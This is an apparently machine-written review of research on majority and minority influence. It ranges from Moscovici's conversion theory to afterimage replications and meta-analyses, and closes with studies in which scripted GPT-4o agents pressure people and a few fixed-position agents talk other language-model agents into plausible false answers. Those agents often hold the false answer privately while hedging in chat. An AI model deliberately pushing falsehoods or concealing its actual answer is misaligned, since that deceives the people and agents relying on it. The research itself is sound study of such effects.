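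How strongly people already disagree with a message may matter too. In two experiments by Erb and colleagues (2002), people who already opposed the message examined it more closely when it came from a minority, while people with moderate attitudes examined it more closely when it came from a majority. Moscovici's theory is about conflict, so it should work best when people already disagree with the message.

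Butera and colleagues also object to defining a minority only by its size. They cite a 1994 meta-analysis in which the conversion pattern was stronger for minorities that belonged to a distinct, usually deviant, social group than for those that were only few in number. In Mackie's experiments, the minority was a number reported by the experimenter. Participants never met its members or saw them refuse to compromise over time, so the experiments could hardly have detected an effect of persistence. Moscovici and Lage's minority did persist, but its members only said "green" and gave no arguments that participants could examine.

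## The view that careful thought and shared group membership decide the outcome

When a minority gives arguments, its success may depend on how closely people read them, or on whether people see the minority as part of their own group. From the 1980s onwards, psychologists built several theories around these two conditions. The theories accept that a minority can change what people privately think, but don't expect it to do so every time. That would help explain why experiments on majorities and minorities kept giving opposite results.

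### How much thought each source gets

Martin and Hewstone (2008) proposed the source-context-elaboration model in *Majority versus minority influence, message processing and attitude change*. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message, for example by looking for objections and comparing the arguments with what one already believes. In the model, the situation mostly determines how much people elaborate, and the source makes a difference only within limits.

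Suppose Ruth picks up one of two versions of a leaflet arguing for a ban on slug pellets. One mentions that most local gardeners support the ban, and the other that only a few do. If Ruth has given up her plot and no longer cares about slugs, she will side with the majority without studying the arguments. If she is about to plant 200 lettuces, she will read either version closely, and her view will depend on the arguments.

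The model's most distinctive prediction is for the middle level, where Ruth has some interest in the question but no pressing reason to study it. In the majority version, she can stop early because so many gardeners are probably right. She can't rely on numbers in the minority version, so she has to read the arguments to find out whether they are sound. Martin and Hewstone think most experiments take place at this middle level, and they expect Moscovici's conversion pattern there.

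Researchers test how closely people read by comparing their responses to strong and weak arguments, as Baker and Petty did. For example, people might rate the ban from 1 to 9 after reading. If their average rating is 6 after a minority's strong arguments and 4 after its weak ones, they probably noticed the difference. If the average is 5.5 after both the strong and weak arguments of a majority, they probably agreed without checking.

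*Systematic and heuristic processing of majority and minority-endorsed messages* (Martin, Hewstone and Martin, 2007) reports two experiments that used this method. One varied how much the issue would affect the participants, and the other used tasks that encouraged more or less thought about the message. Both supported the model. At the low level of relevance or thought, participants accepted the majority's position without examining its arguments. At the middle level, they examined only the minority's arguments, and at the high level they examined both.

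The researchers set the level of thought themselves. Otherwise, they could have explained almost any result afterwards by deciding that participants had thought more or less than expected. However, under the model, people do not examine a majority's message more closely than a minority's at any of its three levels, so Martin and Hewstone's result with the single European currency still needs its separate explanation based on self-interest.

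Butera and colleagues describe two more experiments that are difficult for the model to explain. In 1995 Schuurman and colleagues found that persuasive arguments changed attitudes more when a majority supported them, but only among participants who had no second task to distract them. According to the model, distracted people should rely on how many people hold a view, so the majority should have kept its advantage among them.

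The other experiment, by Horcajo and colleagues in 2010, casts doubt on the method. Some participants learned whether a majority or a minority supported the message only after reading it, so the source could not affect how carefully they read. Among these participants, the difference in effect between strong and weak arguments was larger for the majority. Horcajo and colleagues suggest that majority support made people more confident in what they had thought while reading, so a large difference can reflect confidence as well as careful reading. When participants knew the source in advance, as people in a meeting usually do, the difference was larger for the minority, as Martin and Hewstone would expect.

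### A message from the other side

Researchers can also test whether people thought about a message by giving them a second one that argues the opposite. Ruth will have an answer ready when somebody defends pellets if she turned against them because of what they do to hedgehogs, but not if she only followed the majority.

Martin, Hewstone and Martin (2003), in *Resistance to persuasive messages*, found that participants who read two messages in turn resisted the second more when the first had come from a minority than when it had come from a majority. This held whether the first message agreed with participants' existing views or opposed them. In a further experiment, some people read only the second message, and comparison with them confirmed that participants who had first read a minority's message were resisting the second.

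Later experiments by Martin and Hewstone tested whether careful thought explained why people persuaded by a minority resisted a second, opposing message. They resisted it only if the minority's message contained strong arguments. People persuaded by a majority went back to their original attitudes unless they had expected to have to recall the first message.

This is the model's best evidence, because a warning about memory was enough to shift the advantage from minorities to majorities. It also means majorities can produce lasting private change if people have a reason to study what they say. The warning might have worked just by helping people remember the arguments, whether or not they had evaluated them. That is less likely because weak arguments failed, and people could presumably have remembered those too.

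### The leniency contract

The leaflet experiments leave out who the minority are. Mugny and Pérez had earlier objected to explanations based only on individual thinking, because how people think about a message depends on relations between groups. William Crano's leniency contract starts from those relations. Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, describe it as an unspoken agreement between a majority and a minority in the same group.

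The two gardeners who want a ban belong to Ruth's own group, and their demand doesn't threaten the group's existence. She wants to keep the peace, so she hears them out without insulting them or arguing back very hard. In return, she expects them to accept that nothing will change. She keeps using pellets and still thinks they are fine.

Ruth has nevertheless taken in an argument without criticizing it much. Alvaro and Crano assume that people first accept what they hear and need further effort to reject it, an idea they trace to Spinoza. They also think of attitudes as a network in which activating one affects its neighbours. Ruth is guarding her opinion about pellets but not her opinion about weedkiller, so the argument affects the second. If that opinion shifts far enough, it no longer fits well with her view of pellets, and she may later change that view too.

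In their 1997 study, Alvaro and Crano gave university students a message that argued against allowing gay people to serve in the military. When the message came from a minority of fellow students, it didn't change their views on that issue, but it made them less favourable to gun control, which the message had not mentioned. The message had no comparable effect when it came from a minority outside their group. Earlier research had shown that students' attitudes on the two issues were connected, although the students were unaware of the connection.

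That unnoticed connection matters because Mugny and Pérez's explanation of indirect influence relies on people working out a broader principle. A principle connecting abortion with contraception is fairly easy to see, but one that leads from military service to guns is much harder. Alvaro and Crano conclude that the effect does not require people to recognise a connection at all.

The claim that people shift because they don't argue back has less support. According to Butera and colleagues, indirect change is greatest when the minority's arguments are strong, which would be odd if people accepted them uncritically. In a 2008 experiment by Mucchi Faina and Pagliaro, students considered a minority that wanted to introduce a comprehensive final exam. Some listed good outcomes of meeting that minority, some listed bad ones and some listed both. Those who listed both became more favourable to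 other measures that would make their course harder. If criticism prevented indirect influence, the students who listed only good outcomes should have shifted most. The result fits Moscovici's idea of validation better.

A refusal could also lead to change later in another way. Tormala, DeSensi and Petty told students that either 86 per cent or 14 per cent of their fellow students supported a new university policy. Students agreed more when told that a majority supported it, but those told that a minority did became less certain of their own attitudes. A further study found this loss of certainty only among people who thought they had resisted just because the source was a minority, and who considered that a bad reason. These people were also easier to persuade afterwards. Ruth might therefore change her mind about pellets later, with weedkiller playing no part, because she feels she was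 unfair to the pair.

The contract may also depend on nobody having to settle the question. In a review of the field, *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change* (2022), Prislin noted that most of the research studies individuals responding to a message alone. In studies of groups that had to decide together, people often moved towards the minority in public and on the issue itself. If the gardeners had to agree on a rule about pellets before anyone could leave, Ruth could not listen politely and expect nothing to change.

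### One of us

Alvaro and Crano think an outside minority has little influence on matters of opinion, because people expect outsiders to disagree with them and can dismiss what they say. Self-categorization theory extends this to outside majorities. It holds that people check their opinions against those of people they see as similar to themselves, so only disagreement within their own group makes them uncertain. If Ruth learns that a rival garden has banned pellets, she can decide that they just do things differently there.

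David and Turner, in *Self-categorization principles underlying majority and minority influence*, accept that minorities can change a majority's judgements. They point out that Moscovici originally proposed a single process behind all influence, based on conflict. Self-categorization theory also proposes a single process, but one based on shared identity.

David and Turner tested the theory in two studies in 1996. They found Moscovici's pattern only when the message came from the participants' own group. An in-group majority won more agreement in public and immediately than in private and later, and an in-group minority had the opposite effect. Participants strongly rejected messages from both out-group majorities and out-group minorities, in public and in private.

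However, the groups in these studies differed over the issue under discussion. The in-group's message agreed with participants' initial views, and the out-group's message went against them. Participants may have rejected the out-group partly because of what its members said.

A study in 1999 is more convincing because the minority stayed the same and only the setting changed. Feminist participants received a message from an extreme minority of feminists. When the setting drew attention to differences among feminists, the extreme ones looked like outsiders. When it drew attention to the difference between feminists and another group, they looked like fellow members, and it was mainly then that participants moved towards them after a delay. Ruth might similarly feel closer to the pair if a developer wanted to build on the garden. (Someone who runs a group of language-model agents can change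 the label in one line of instructions, which need not have the same effect.)

Butera and colleagues point out that the theory explains why people pay attention to members of their own group, but not why a minority's influence should be delayed while a majority's is immediate.

Pérez and Mugny found a more serious exception in 1987. They gave 165 Spanish schoolgirls aged 15 to 18 a message in favour of voluntary abortion, which most of the girls opposed, and presented it as the view of a minority of either women or men. The male source had, if anything, more influence on the girls' views of abortion, but the female source had more influence on their views of contraception, a related issue. Alvaro and Crano warn that the experiment is hard to interpret because it had no majority source and defined the groups by gender.

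Mugny and Pérez explain such results by the social risk of agreeing. If Ruth sides with two disreputable members of her own garden, people may think that she is like them. If the same idea comes from a garden across town, she can adopt it without appearing to join anyone. According to a later attempt to combine the two theories, in-group minorities are more persuasive when agreement poses little threat to a person's identity, and out-group minorities are more persuasive when it poses a large one. This fits the known results, but it is useful as a prediction only if researchers measure the threat before they see who was persuaded.

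Alvaro and Crano allow another exception for questions that have a correct answer, where outsiders can be a useful check because they don't share the group's biases. For example, Ruth might listen to a stranger who has counted the dead hedgehogs, even though she may not care what the stranger thinks of her garden.

Careful thought and group membership can also work together, but they don't always lead people to the truth. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) studied statements that people could interpret in two ways, such as "I would not approve of a friend who took illegal drugs". In a pretest with 60 students, 69 per cent took this to mean staying friends without condoning the habit, and 31 per cent took it to mean something harsher, such as ending the friendship.

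In the main experiment, students at Texas A&M University learned that American students there, who supposedly made up 87 per cent of the university, disagreed with them about such a statement. Only those for whom being a student was important to their identity moved towards the majority. In a second experiment, people learned that a minority they disliked shared their opinion. Those who saw that group as relevant to how they defined themselves moved away from the opinion they had just expressed.

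Both shifts depended on how people interpreted the statements. They thought about the issue, but in a way that let them reach the position they preferred. Wood and colleagues measured identification instead of assigning it, and in the first experiment they excluded 98 of the original 198 participants for identifying only moderately. The results therefore come from the two ends of the range, and people who identify strongly with their university may differ from the rest in other ways.

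### Better answers from a wrong minority

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that a minority can help people even when it doesn't persuade them. People who face a majority that disagrees with them tend to assume that it is right and worry about its disapproval, and this stress narrows their attention to the majority's answer. People who face a minority assume that it is wrong and have less to fear from it, so they are calmer and consider the problem from more sides. They may then find a good answer that nobody had suggested.

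Nemeth's account avoids the weakest step in conversion theory, the claim that looking closely at a minority's position leads people to agree with it. In her account, the closer look matters because of what else people notice. But someone who finds a new answer this way has not moved towards the minority's position, so this isn't minority influence in the usual sense.

Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, tested an early version of the idea with hidden figures. Groups of six saw slides showing a standard figure and six comparison figures, and had to find every comparison figure that contained the standard one. Of the three that did, one was easy to spot and two were hard. Either four or two accomplices named the easy figure and one difficult figure, which was correct in some groups and wrong in others.

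Butera and colleagues report that participants copied the accomplices' two answers more often when the accomplices were the majority. When the accomplices were the minority, participants found more correct figures that the accomplices had not named, whether or not the accomplices were right about the difficult figure.

The minority increased only the number of correct answers, so participants weren't simply guessing more. Four figures remained after the accomplices had named theirs. Only one of the four was correct if the accomplices were right, and two were correct if they were wrong. Random guesses would therefore have added at least as many wrong figures as right ones.

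The design shares a weakness with Moscovici and Lage's blue-slide experiment, because participants who faced the minority also had more real participants beside them. If they heard each other's answers, they could have picked up some of the extra figures from one another.

In other experiments, minorities also led people to make more original associations, use more strategies and look for information on all sides of an issue. But in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone reported a result that contradicted Nemeth's theory. Their participants read a problem with one of three solutions and then tried to solve a similar problem. In this task they could reuse a solution they had already seen, whereas looking further helped people find the hidden figures, so the benefit of a minority may depend on the kind of problem.

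De Dreu and De Vries connected Nemeth's idea with indirect influence in 1993. They asked students about a proposed university admission exam and about the relation between grants and academic results. In one condition, students had to divide 100 points between the source's position and their own, so they couldn't ignore the source. In that condition, the minority had more influence than the majority on the question about grants. Wider thinking could therefore change people's opinions on related issues as well as help them solve puzzles.

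### Outsiders, inattention and weak arguments

The four accounts are easiest to tell apart when conditions are bad for the minority. The table shows what each one implies.

| Account | The minority are outsiders | Nobody thinks hard | The minority's arguments are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-context-elaboration model | No separate prediction | People side with the majority | People who read them closely are not persuaded |
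| Leniency contract | Little influence on matters of opinion, but possibly some on questions of fact | Related attitudes can still shift if people listen without arguing | Little shift in related attitudes |
| Self-categorization theory | People reject the message in public and in private | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Nemeth's theory | No separate prediction | No new answers | People may still find better answers of their own |

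Some of these entries are inferences. For example, Nemeth's accomplices gave no arguments, but if a wrong answer can help people think, a weak argument presumably can too.

*No guts, no glory*, a 2006 paper on minorities who put up with harassment for their views, reports results that don't fit the table well. In its second study, whether the minority belonged to participants' own group made almost no difference, contrary to both the leniency contract and self-categorization theory. Harassed minorities were more persuasive on several measures than a control group in which everyone argued for acquittal, but there was no sign that participants had thought more carefully about the minorities' arguments. Some of the effects appeared only when those arguments were weak. Participants may have taken the minority's willingness to put up with harassment as evidence that it meant what it said, which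 is closer to Moscovici's idea of behavioural style than to any of the four accounts.

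## Do minorities change private judgement in a way majorities do not?

Most of Moscovici's critics accept that minorities sometimes change what people privately think, but disagree with him about whether majorities do so just as readily. If they do, there is little reason to propose a separate process for minorities.

The colour-threshold test supported Moscovici's view, but participants had to answer with the words "blue" and "green", which they had just heard the accomplices use. After criticism from the psychologists Leon Festinger and John Lanzetta and a suggestion from Robert Zajonc, Moscovici and Personnaz looked for a measure that didn't use either word.

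### A colour nobody had named

Anyone who looks at a coloured patch for a while and then at a white surface briefly sees the complementary colour. Blue leaves a yellow-orange afterimage, and green leaves a red-purple one. If participants had only started saying "green", their afterimages should have stayed yellow-orange, but if they had come to see the slide as greener, the afterimages should have moved towards red-purple. The participants knew nothing about complementary colours, so they couldn't work out which afterimage went with "green".

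The 46 participants were women studying at the University of Paris. Each sat in a dark room with one other woman, who was an accomplice. The same blue slide appeared for 10 seconds at a time, followed by 20 seconds of white screen.

| Phase | Trials | What the participant and the accomplice did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Both wrote down the colour of the slide and of the afterimage |
| 2 | 15 | Both named the colour of the slide aloud; the accomplice went first and always said "green" |
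| 3 | 15 | Both wrote down the two colours again |
| 4 | 5 | The accomplice left for an "urgent appointment", and the participant continued alone |

After the first phase, the experimenter gave participants a sheet of invented results attributed to earlier participants. In the majority condition, 81.8 per cent of them had supposedly seen the slide as green and 18.2 per cent as blue. In the minority condition, the figures were reversed. Ten control participants wrote all their answers down and saw no percentages.

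This design avoids the main problem with Moscovici and Lage's experiment, in which participants who faced the minority also had more real participants beside them than those who faced the majority. Here everyone faced one accomplice who said the same word, and only the sheet differed. But the sheet also had to show that the woman who said "green" wasn't simply eccentric, as a second accomplice would have done.

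Participants rated their afterimages from 1 (yellow) to 9 (purple), so a higher score is closer to the afterimage of green. Moscovici and Personnaz then repeated the two main conditions with 28 more participants, this time with five trials in every phase.

| Condition | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minority (18 people) | −0.203 | +0.269 | +0.338 |
| First experiment, majority (18) | +0.199 | −0.143 | −0.180 |
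| First experiment, control (10) | +0.009 | −0.236 | −0.290 |
| Second experiment, minority (14) | 5.10 | 6.35 | 6.59 |
| Second experiment, majority (14) | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.71 |

In both experiments, the afterimages moved significantly towards red-purple only in the minority condition, and they moved slightly further after the accomplice left. In the second experiment, the average afterimage in that condition went from "red" to between "red-pink" and "pink".

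The scores from the first experiment are harder to interpret. They are standard scores, which show how many standard deviations each group was from the average of all participants in that phase. If one group rises, another has to fall, and a drift shared by all three groups would not show up. The minority and majority groups also started 0.4 apart, before anyone had tried to influence them. The second experiment has neither problem, because it reports the ratings themselves and the two groups started at the same level.

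The public answers fit conversion theory less well. About 5 per cent of the answers in the second phase were "green", and these came from around five people. The majority and minority conditions did not differ significantly. So the majority didn't produce the compliance that the theory predicts. Butera and colleagues suggest that a single accomplice put too little pressure on participants.

None of the participants admitted afterwards to having been influenced. They had called the slide blue at least 90 per cent of the time, and Moscovici and Personnaz concluded that the participants' perception had changed without their noticing. But they called the results provisional because afterimages are unstable, nobody fully understood how they work, and experimenters had rarely produced a real change in perception. Groups of 14 and 18 people also seem small for such a surprising effect.

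### The same experiment in other hands

The journal that published the experiment printed two replications in the same issue. Butera and colleagues report that Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift towards red-purple with the majority as well as the minority. They suggested that hearing an odd answer makes people look more carefully at the slide, whoever gives it.

Sorrentino, King and Leo, in *The influence of the minority on perception*, tested only the minority condition. They failed to reproduce the result with either the original measure or another one. On further analysis, they found the shift among participants who had been suspicious about the experiment. Someone who suspects a trick has a good reason to study the slide closely. However, they proposed this explanation only after the replication had failed, so it needed a separate test.

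Moscovici and Personnaz replied to Doms and Van Avermaet that the replication had confirmed their own finding for minorities. They pointed out that with majorities, the afterimages had changed when the accomplice left. They argued that a source's departure has its own effect, which they and others had already seen in different experiments. People may resist while somebody is pressing them and give way once that person has gone.

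That may be true, but it weakens conversion theory's claim that people stop agreeing with a majority once it is gone. If people's perception moves towards the majority's answer after the majority leaves, majorities can change private judgement too.

Moscovici and Personnaz added that even a complete failure to replicate would not show that conformity and innovation were the same. They wrote, "There are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." It is true that one colour task can't settle how the suffragettes won. But they had chosen the afterimage because it was supposed to be better evidence than the disks, so it is hard to justify discounting it when it doesn't give the result they expected.

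### A slide with green in it

The slide was a problem because participants may have seen some green in it before anybody mentioned green. Its light had a dominant wavelength of 486.8 nanometres, a blue close to green, and ranged from 430 to 540 nanometres, which is green at the upper end. Moscovici and Personnaz described the colour as "cyanic". In their second experiment, the first afterimage ratings averaged about 5, or "red", although a blue slide should have left a yellow-orange afterimage, at the bottom of the scale.

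If the colour of Moscovici's slide was ambiguous, people who looked at it more closely could have seen more green without believing the accomplice. Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, tested this with an unambiguously blue slide. Closer attention to that slide should shift the afterimage towards yellow-orange, the opposite of the direction Moscovici predicted. The afterimage did shift towards yellow-orange, with majorities as well as minorities. Control participants, who had no source of influence, showed no shift, so repeating the task was not enough to cause it.

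Moscovici could answer that close attention to the slide is what he meant by validation. But a majority prompted it too, and he had said that people facing a majority attend to the relationship instead. The direction of the shift is a bigger problem. Under conversion theory, people who examine the slide should come to see it more as the minority does, but with a pure blue slide they moved further from the minority's view. This supports the objection that examining an object doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the view of whoever drew attention to it. When the minority happens to be partly right, close examination moves people toward its view and so looks like conversion.

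Martin (1998) reported five more attempts in a second paper. Afterimages moved towards red-purple with both majorities and minorities, but only when there were more trials after the attempt at influence than before it. In all five experiments, they also shifted gradually towards red-purple from one trial to the next within a phase. Moscovici and Personnaz's first experiment had five trials in phase 1 and 15 in phase 3, so its phase 3 average would tend to be closer to red-purple whatever the accomplice said.

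This drift can't explain everything they found, because their majority and minority groups had the same number of trials, and their second experiment had five in each phase. The original difference between the groups was more likely due to chance, since Doms and Van Avermaet and then Martin found similar shifts with majorities and minorities, but minorities may have had a stronger effect on those Paris students.

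The role of suspicion is less settled. Suspicion made no difference with the pure blue slide, perhaps because that slide has no hidden green for a suspicious person to find. But Butera and colleagues report that the shift was stronger among suspicious participants in the five later experiments.

Martin concluded that the experiments cast doubt on the afterimage as a test of conversion theory. That doubt weakens the failed replications as well as the original study, because if afterimages mostly reflect attention, suspicion and the number of trials, they are poor evidence of whether anyone has privately changed their mind. Martin's 1998 experiments are the latest afterimage replications that Butera and colleagues list in their 2016 chapter, and there don't appear to have been any since.

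### Ninety-seven experiments together

In the 1994 meta-analysis, Wendy Wood and four colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence. They compared minorities with majorities, and with control groups that had received no message, on three kinds of measure. Wood and colleagues summarise the results in their 1996 paper on self-definition.

Direct measures, public or private, were questions about the issue itself. With indirect measures, people were mostly unaware that their answers had anything to do with the message. For example, if a minority argued that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution, the researchers might then ask whether individuals are. Indirect measures therefore include slightly more than questions about a different issue, since that question is still about pollution.

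| Comparison | What conversion theory predicts | What the meta-analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's effect in public and in private, on the issue itself | Larger in private | About the same |
| Minority's direct and indirect effects | Larger on indirect measures | Larger on indirect measures |
| Majority against minority, in public | Majority has more influence | Majority has more influence |
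| Majority against minority, in private on the issue itself | Minority has more influence | Majority has more influence |
| Majority against minority, on indirect measures | Minority has more influence | No difference |

Compared with the control groups, minorities had a small to moderate influence on people's views of the issue itself, in public as well as in private, and a significantly greater influence on indirect measures. Public influence by a minority is therefore not as rare as conversion theory suggests. Prislin points to similar evidence from research on newcomers, who start out as a minority in a group and can change how its existing members openly behave.

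Butera and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis as showing that minorities had more latent than manifest influence. This is correct if "latent" refers to the indirect measures, but privacy alone made no difference. If Ruth won't raise her hand for a ban on slug pellets, she is apparently no more likely to support one on an unsigned form. She is more likely to show some change if the form asks about a related issue and she doesn't notice its connection to the pair's argument.

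Wood and colleagues suggest this happens because, even in private, people don't want to see themselves as agreeing with a disreputable minority. Deutsch and Gerard's original definition of normative influence allowed for this, because it included people's expectations of themselves. The suggestion would also explain why the conversion pattern was stronger for minorities from deviant social groups. People held back from agreeing on direct measures when the minority was, for example, an international feminist organisation that held night marches, but not when it was described only as a percentage.

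The results for majorities fit Moscovici's theory less well. Majorities influenced people's private answers more than minorities did, which should not happen if majorities mainly produce public agreement. The two had equal influence on indirect measures. Minorities had more effect on those measures than no message did, so majorities presumably did too.

A later experiment, *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018), also found private conformity to majorities. Participants saw the answers of two or three accomplices. With two accomplices, a little under half of the effect on public answers was informational influence, the part that remains when people answer in private. The sample was small, but that share is higher than the roughly one third of errors that remained among Asch's "late" subjects.

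An average over 97 experiments can also hide differences between people. Butera and colleagues describe three studies, published in 2011, of participants who already had positive attitudes towards homosexuality. Those mainly concerned with duties and avoiding trouble became more positive when they heard that a majority agreed with them, while those mainly concerned with ideals and aspirations were influenced more by a minority. If this is right, which source changes people more may depend on the person. However, these participants heard support for a view they already held, whereas conversion theory is about people who disagree with the source.

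### An effect after ten days

The best recent support for Moscovici comes from studies by Tafani, Souchet, Codaccioni and Mugny (2003), which Butera and colleagues describe. The studies concerned people's idea of what a drug is, the kind of widely shared idea that Moscovici had called a social representation. His followers distinguish the central core of a representation from the details around it. If people think a substance has to be addictive to count as a drug, then addiction is part of the core. People can change their minds about a detail fairly easily, but if the core changes, they have redefined what a drug is.

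Tafani and colleagues set up majorities and minorities in the same way as Moscovici and Lage, and had them argue for a different definition of drugs. They measured manifest influence by counting how many participants went along with the source at least once, and latent influence by testing each participant alone before and after the discussion to see how far the core had changed.

In the first study, the majority won over more people in the discussion than the minority did, and both did better than a control condition with no source. The core changed significantly more in the minority condition than in the majority and control conditions, which did not differ from each other. The second study found the same two differences. Ten days later, the minority's effect on the core was still there, while the majority had no significant effect.

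This is almost exactly what conversion theory predicts, and it concerns something with more content than the colour of a slide. The delay also makes it unlikely that participants were just repeating words they had recently heard. But if Tafani and colleagues also copied the 1976 group sizes, participants facing the minority again had more fellow participants with them, which might have left them freer to think about its definition. The ten-day result also consists of one significant effect and one non-significant effect, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two.

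Tafani's studies and the meta-analysis may disagree because they cover different kinds of minority. The meta-analysis included minorities that people knew only as a percentage, which could not repeat their position or refuse a compromise. Tafani's participants had the minority in front of them. It is quite possible that majorities generally change private opinions at least as much as minorities do, and that a minority people have to argue with is an exception. Replications of the drug studies would help to test this. They should be independent, because Gabriel Mugny, who co-wrote the studies, has long worked on Moscovici's side of the debate.

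### One person and three agents

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, studied this question with AI agents as the source of influence and people as the targets. The study shows what happens when AI agents take the role of Moscovici's accomplices, but not how agents influence each other.

The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each joined a group chat with three agents that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The software first asked for the participant's opinion and then assigned the agents' positions to suit:

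- In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and the other two agreed with her.
- In the diffusion condition, the chat began with one opponent, but a second agent changed sides in the third round and the last one in the fourth.

Everybody discussed one question of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". They gave their opinion, on a scale from −50 to +50, and their confidence before the chat and after each of the four rounds.

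The three conditions hardly differed on questions of value. Opinions moved more on the factual statements. In Lee and Lee's model, the average distance from the starting opinion over the four rounds was about 31 points with the majority, 24 with the minority and 18 with diffusion. The gap between the majority and the minority was statistically significant after the third and fourth rounds.

Those figures count movement in either direction, including people who became surer of their original view. When opposite movements cancel out, the same model gives similar net shifts away from the participant's original side for the majority (three agents in agreement) and the minority (one agent with two others against it), at about 12 and 13 points. The net shift with diffusion was about 3 points.

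Lee and Lee found no reliable differences between the conditions on this measure, even though that result appears to favour the minority. They also had no control group that answered the questions five times without any agents. People who start near one end of a scale have more room to move back than to move further out, so some of the net shift could have happened without the agents. Some participants may also have moved because the opposing agent was right, as it would be for someone who began by thinking that koalas are bears.

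Lee and Lee see signs of something like conversion in the minority condition. On the factual statements, 14 of 43 participants (33 per cent) in that condition moved steadily away from their original opinion, compared with 10 of 41 (24 per cent) in the majority condition. They also suggest that the minority's influence was delayed, as Moscovici would expect, but the differences between conditions did not change significantly over the four rounds. The chat ended within minutes, and nobody asked participants for their opinions again later.

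The study doesn't have separate public and private answers either, only the opinions participants entered with a slider. To tell compliance from conversion, Lee and Lee asked participants afterwards whether social pressure had made them answer differently from what they believed (compliance) and whether their actual belief had changed (conversion). The average rating was 2.20 for compliance and 4.62 for conversion. Neither differed significantly between the three conditions, though both were higher on factual statements and among people who were more open to AI.

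Most people thought they had been persuaded rather than pressured, even when all three agents opposed them. But these ratings show how people explained their own answers, and are much weaker evidence of what actually happened. Few people like to admit that they gave in to a group, especially a group of chatbots. And according to Moscovici and Personnaz, conversion happens without people noticing, so someone who had converted would give herself a low rating. The ratings did not differ between conditions, but they would be weak evidence about conversion theory whether they differed or not.

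Lee and Lee write that participants rated the minority agent as more trustworthy, useful and competent than the majority agents. But the score for the minority condition also averages in the two agents who agreed with the participant, and people tend to like those who agree with them. The dissenting agent's own ratings were slightly lower than those of the two agreeing agents, though not significantly.

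The written comments better explain why people moved. Several participants found the lone dissenter persuasive when it gave details they could check, and stubborn when it was vague. A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, adds that some dismissed the two agreeable agents as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. In the majority condition, some correctly suspected that the agents' agreement was scripted. One person in that condition felt safe because all the agents agreed with what they already thought, although the software had instructed all three to disagree. Someone in the diffusion condition, who had watched the agents change sides, described compliance most plainly, writing, "I aligned publicly but wasn't fully convinced."

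## The case that a persistent minority converts language-model agents

Researchers can test conversion theory more directly on agents than Lee and Lee could on people, because asking an agent for a private answer doesn't affect what it does next. Huang and colleagues asked after every round and found that a few agents with fixed positions changed the other agents' private answers much more than those agents' public messages, as conversion theory predicts for a minority source.

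### Half the group misled

Huang and colleagues ran their ten-agent, 16-round discussions on 143 factual questions from three public question sets. They put each question to a group with no fixed-position agent, a group with one, and a group with three that all argued for the same false answer. They repeated this with six models, including versions of Google's Gemini and Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. None of the six was among the strongest models available in October 2026, so the best current agents may behave differently.

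The false answers were plausible. When the question was who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*, for example, the fixed-position agents argued for Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. The model that screened the questions almost never gave the chosen false answer on its own, and only 0.2 per cent of the ordinary agents gave it before discussion.

| Fixed-position agents | Ordinary agents giving the false answer in private after round 16 | Range across models and question sets |
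|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0–3% |
| One | 44.8% | 19–74% |
| Three | 60.5% | 27–81% |

Discussion did almost no harm in groups without a fixed-position agent, so nearly all the false answers in the other groups must have started with the agents arguing for them. Another language model assigned the labels, but a second model agreed with 87.5 per cent of them. Correcting for the disagreements would lower the 60.5 per cent figure only to 57.8 per cent.

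The change was also quick. With three fixed-position agents, five of the six models reached half of their final error rate after one round, and about 80 per cent of the eventual error had appeared by round 4. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which had the lowest error rate after the first round (23 per cent) and the highest at the end (76 per cent).

Knowing the right answer beforehand did little to stop agents from later giving a false one. On one question set, gpt-oss-120b and Tencent's Hy3 preview each answered 85 per cent correctly before the discussion. After facing three fixed-position agents, gpt-oss-120b gave the false answer to 80 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, and Hy3 did so for 25 per cent.

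### A false answer that few agents voiced

The evidence for conversion comes from comparing these private answers with the messages. With three fixed-position agents in the group, the ordinary agents' private answers were false after 51.6 per cent of their turns, but they endorsed the false answer in only 19.7 per cent. (Both figures are averages over all the rounds, which is why the first is lower than the final 60.5 per cent.)

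When an agent's private answer was false, its message endorsed the falsehood 34.3 per cent of the time, ignored it 36.6 per cent of the time, treated it as one possibility 21.2 per cent of the time, and rejected it 7.4 per cent of the time. In one discussion, about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, three fixed-position agents argued for Orchies instead of Amsterdam. By the second round, an agent called Grace was answering "Orchies" in private. Grace still seemed undecided in the chat, only remarking on how many of the group had come across Amsterdam and asking whether there was a reason for the discrepancy.

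Since the private question came after the round, some agents might have changed their minds only after speaking. Huang and colleagues checked this by comparing the first speaker's message in each round with the private answer given just before it. Among first speakers whose private answer was false, 56.2 per cent of messages hedged on the claim or ignored it, compared with 57.8 per cent among all agents, so timing explains very little of the gap.

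The gap could also arise because nobody has to state an answer in free conversation. Huang and colleagues counter that agents were often willing to take a side, since those with the true answer rejected the false claim in 61.9 per cent of their turns. But an agent has more reason to reply to a claim it rejects than to one it accepts, so some of the agents that kept quiet about their false answers may have had nothing to add.

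### Does this match Moscovici?

Huang and colleagues write that their result matches minority influence in people, and cite both Moscovici and the 1994 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues. The result matches Moscovici's theory but fits the meta-analysis less well. In the meta-analysis, privacy alone made no difference, and minorities had a larger effect only on indirect measures, which Huang and colleagues didn't include.

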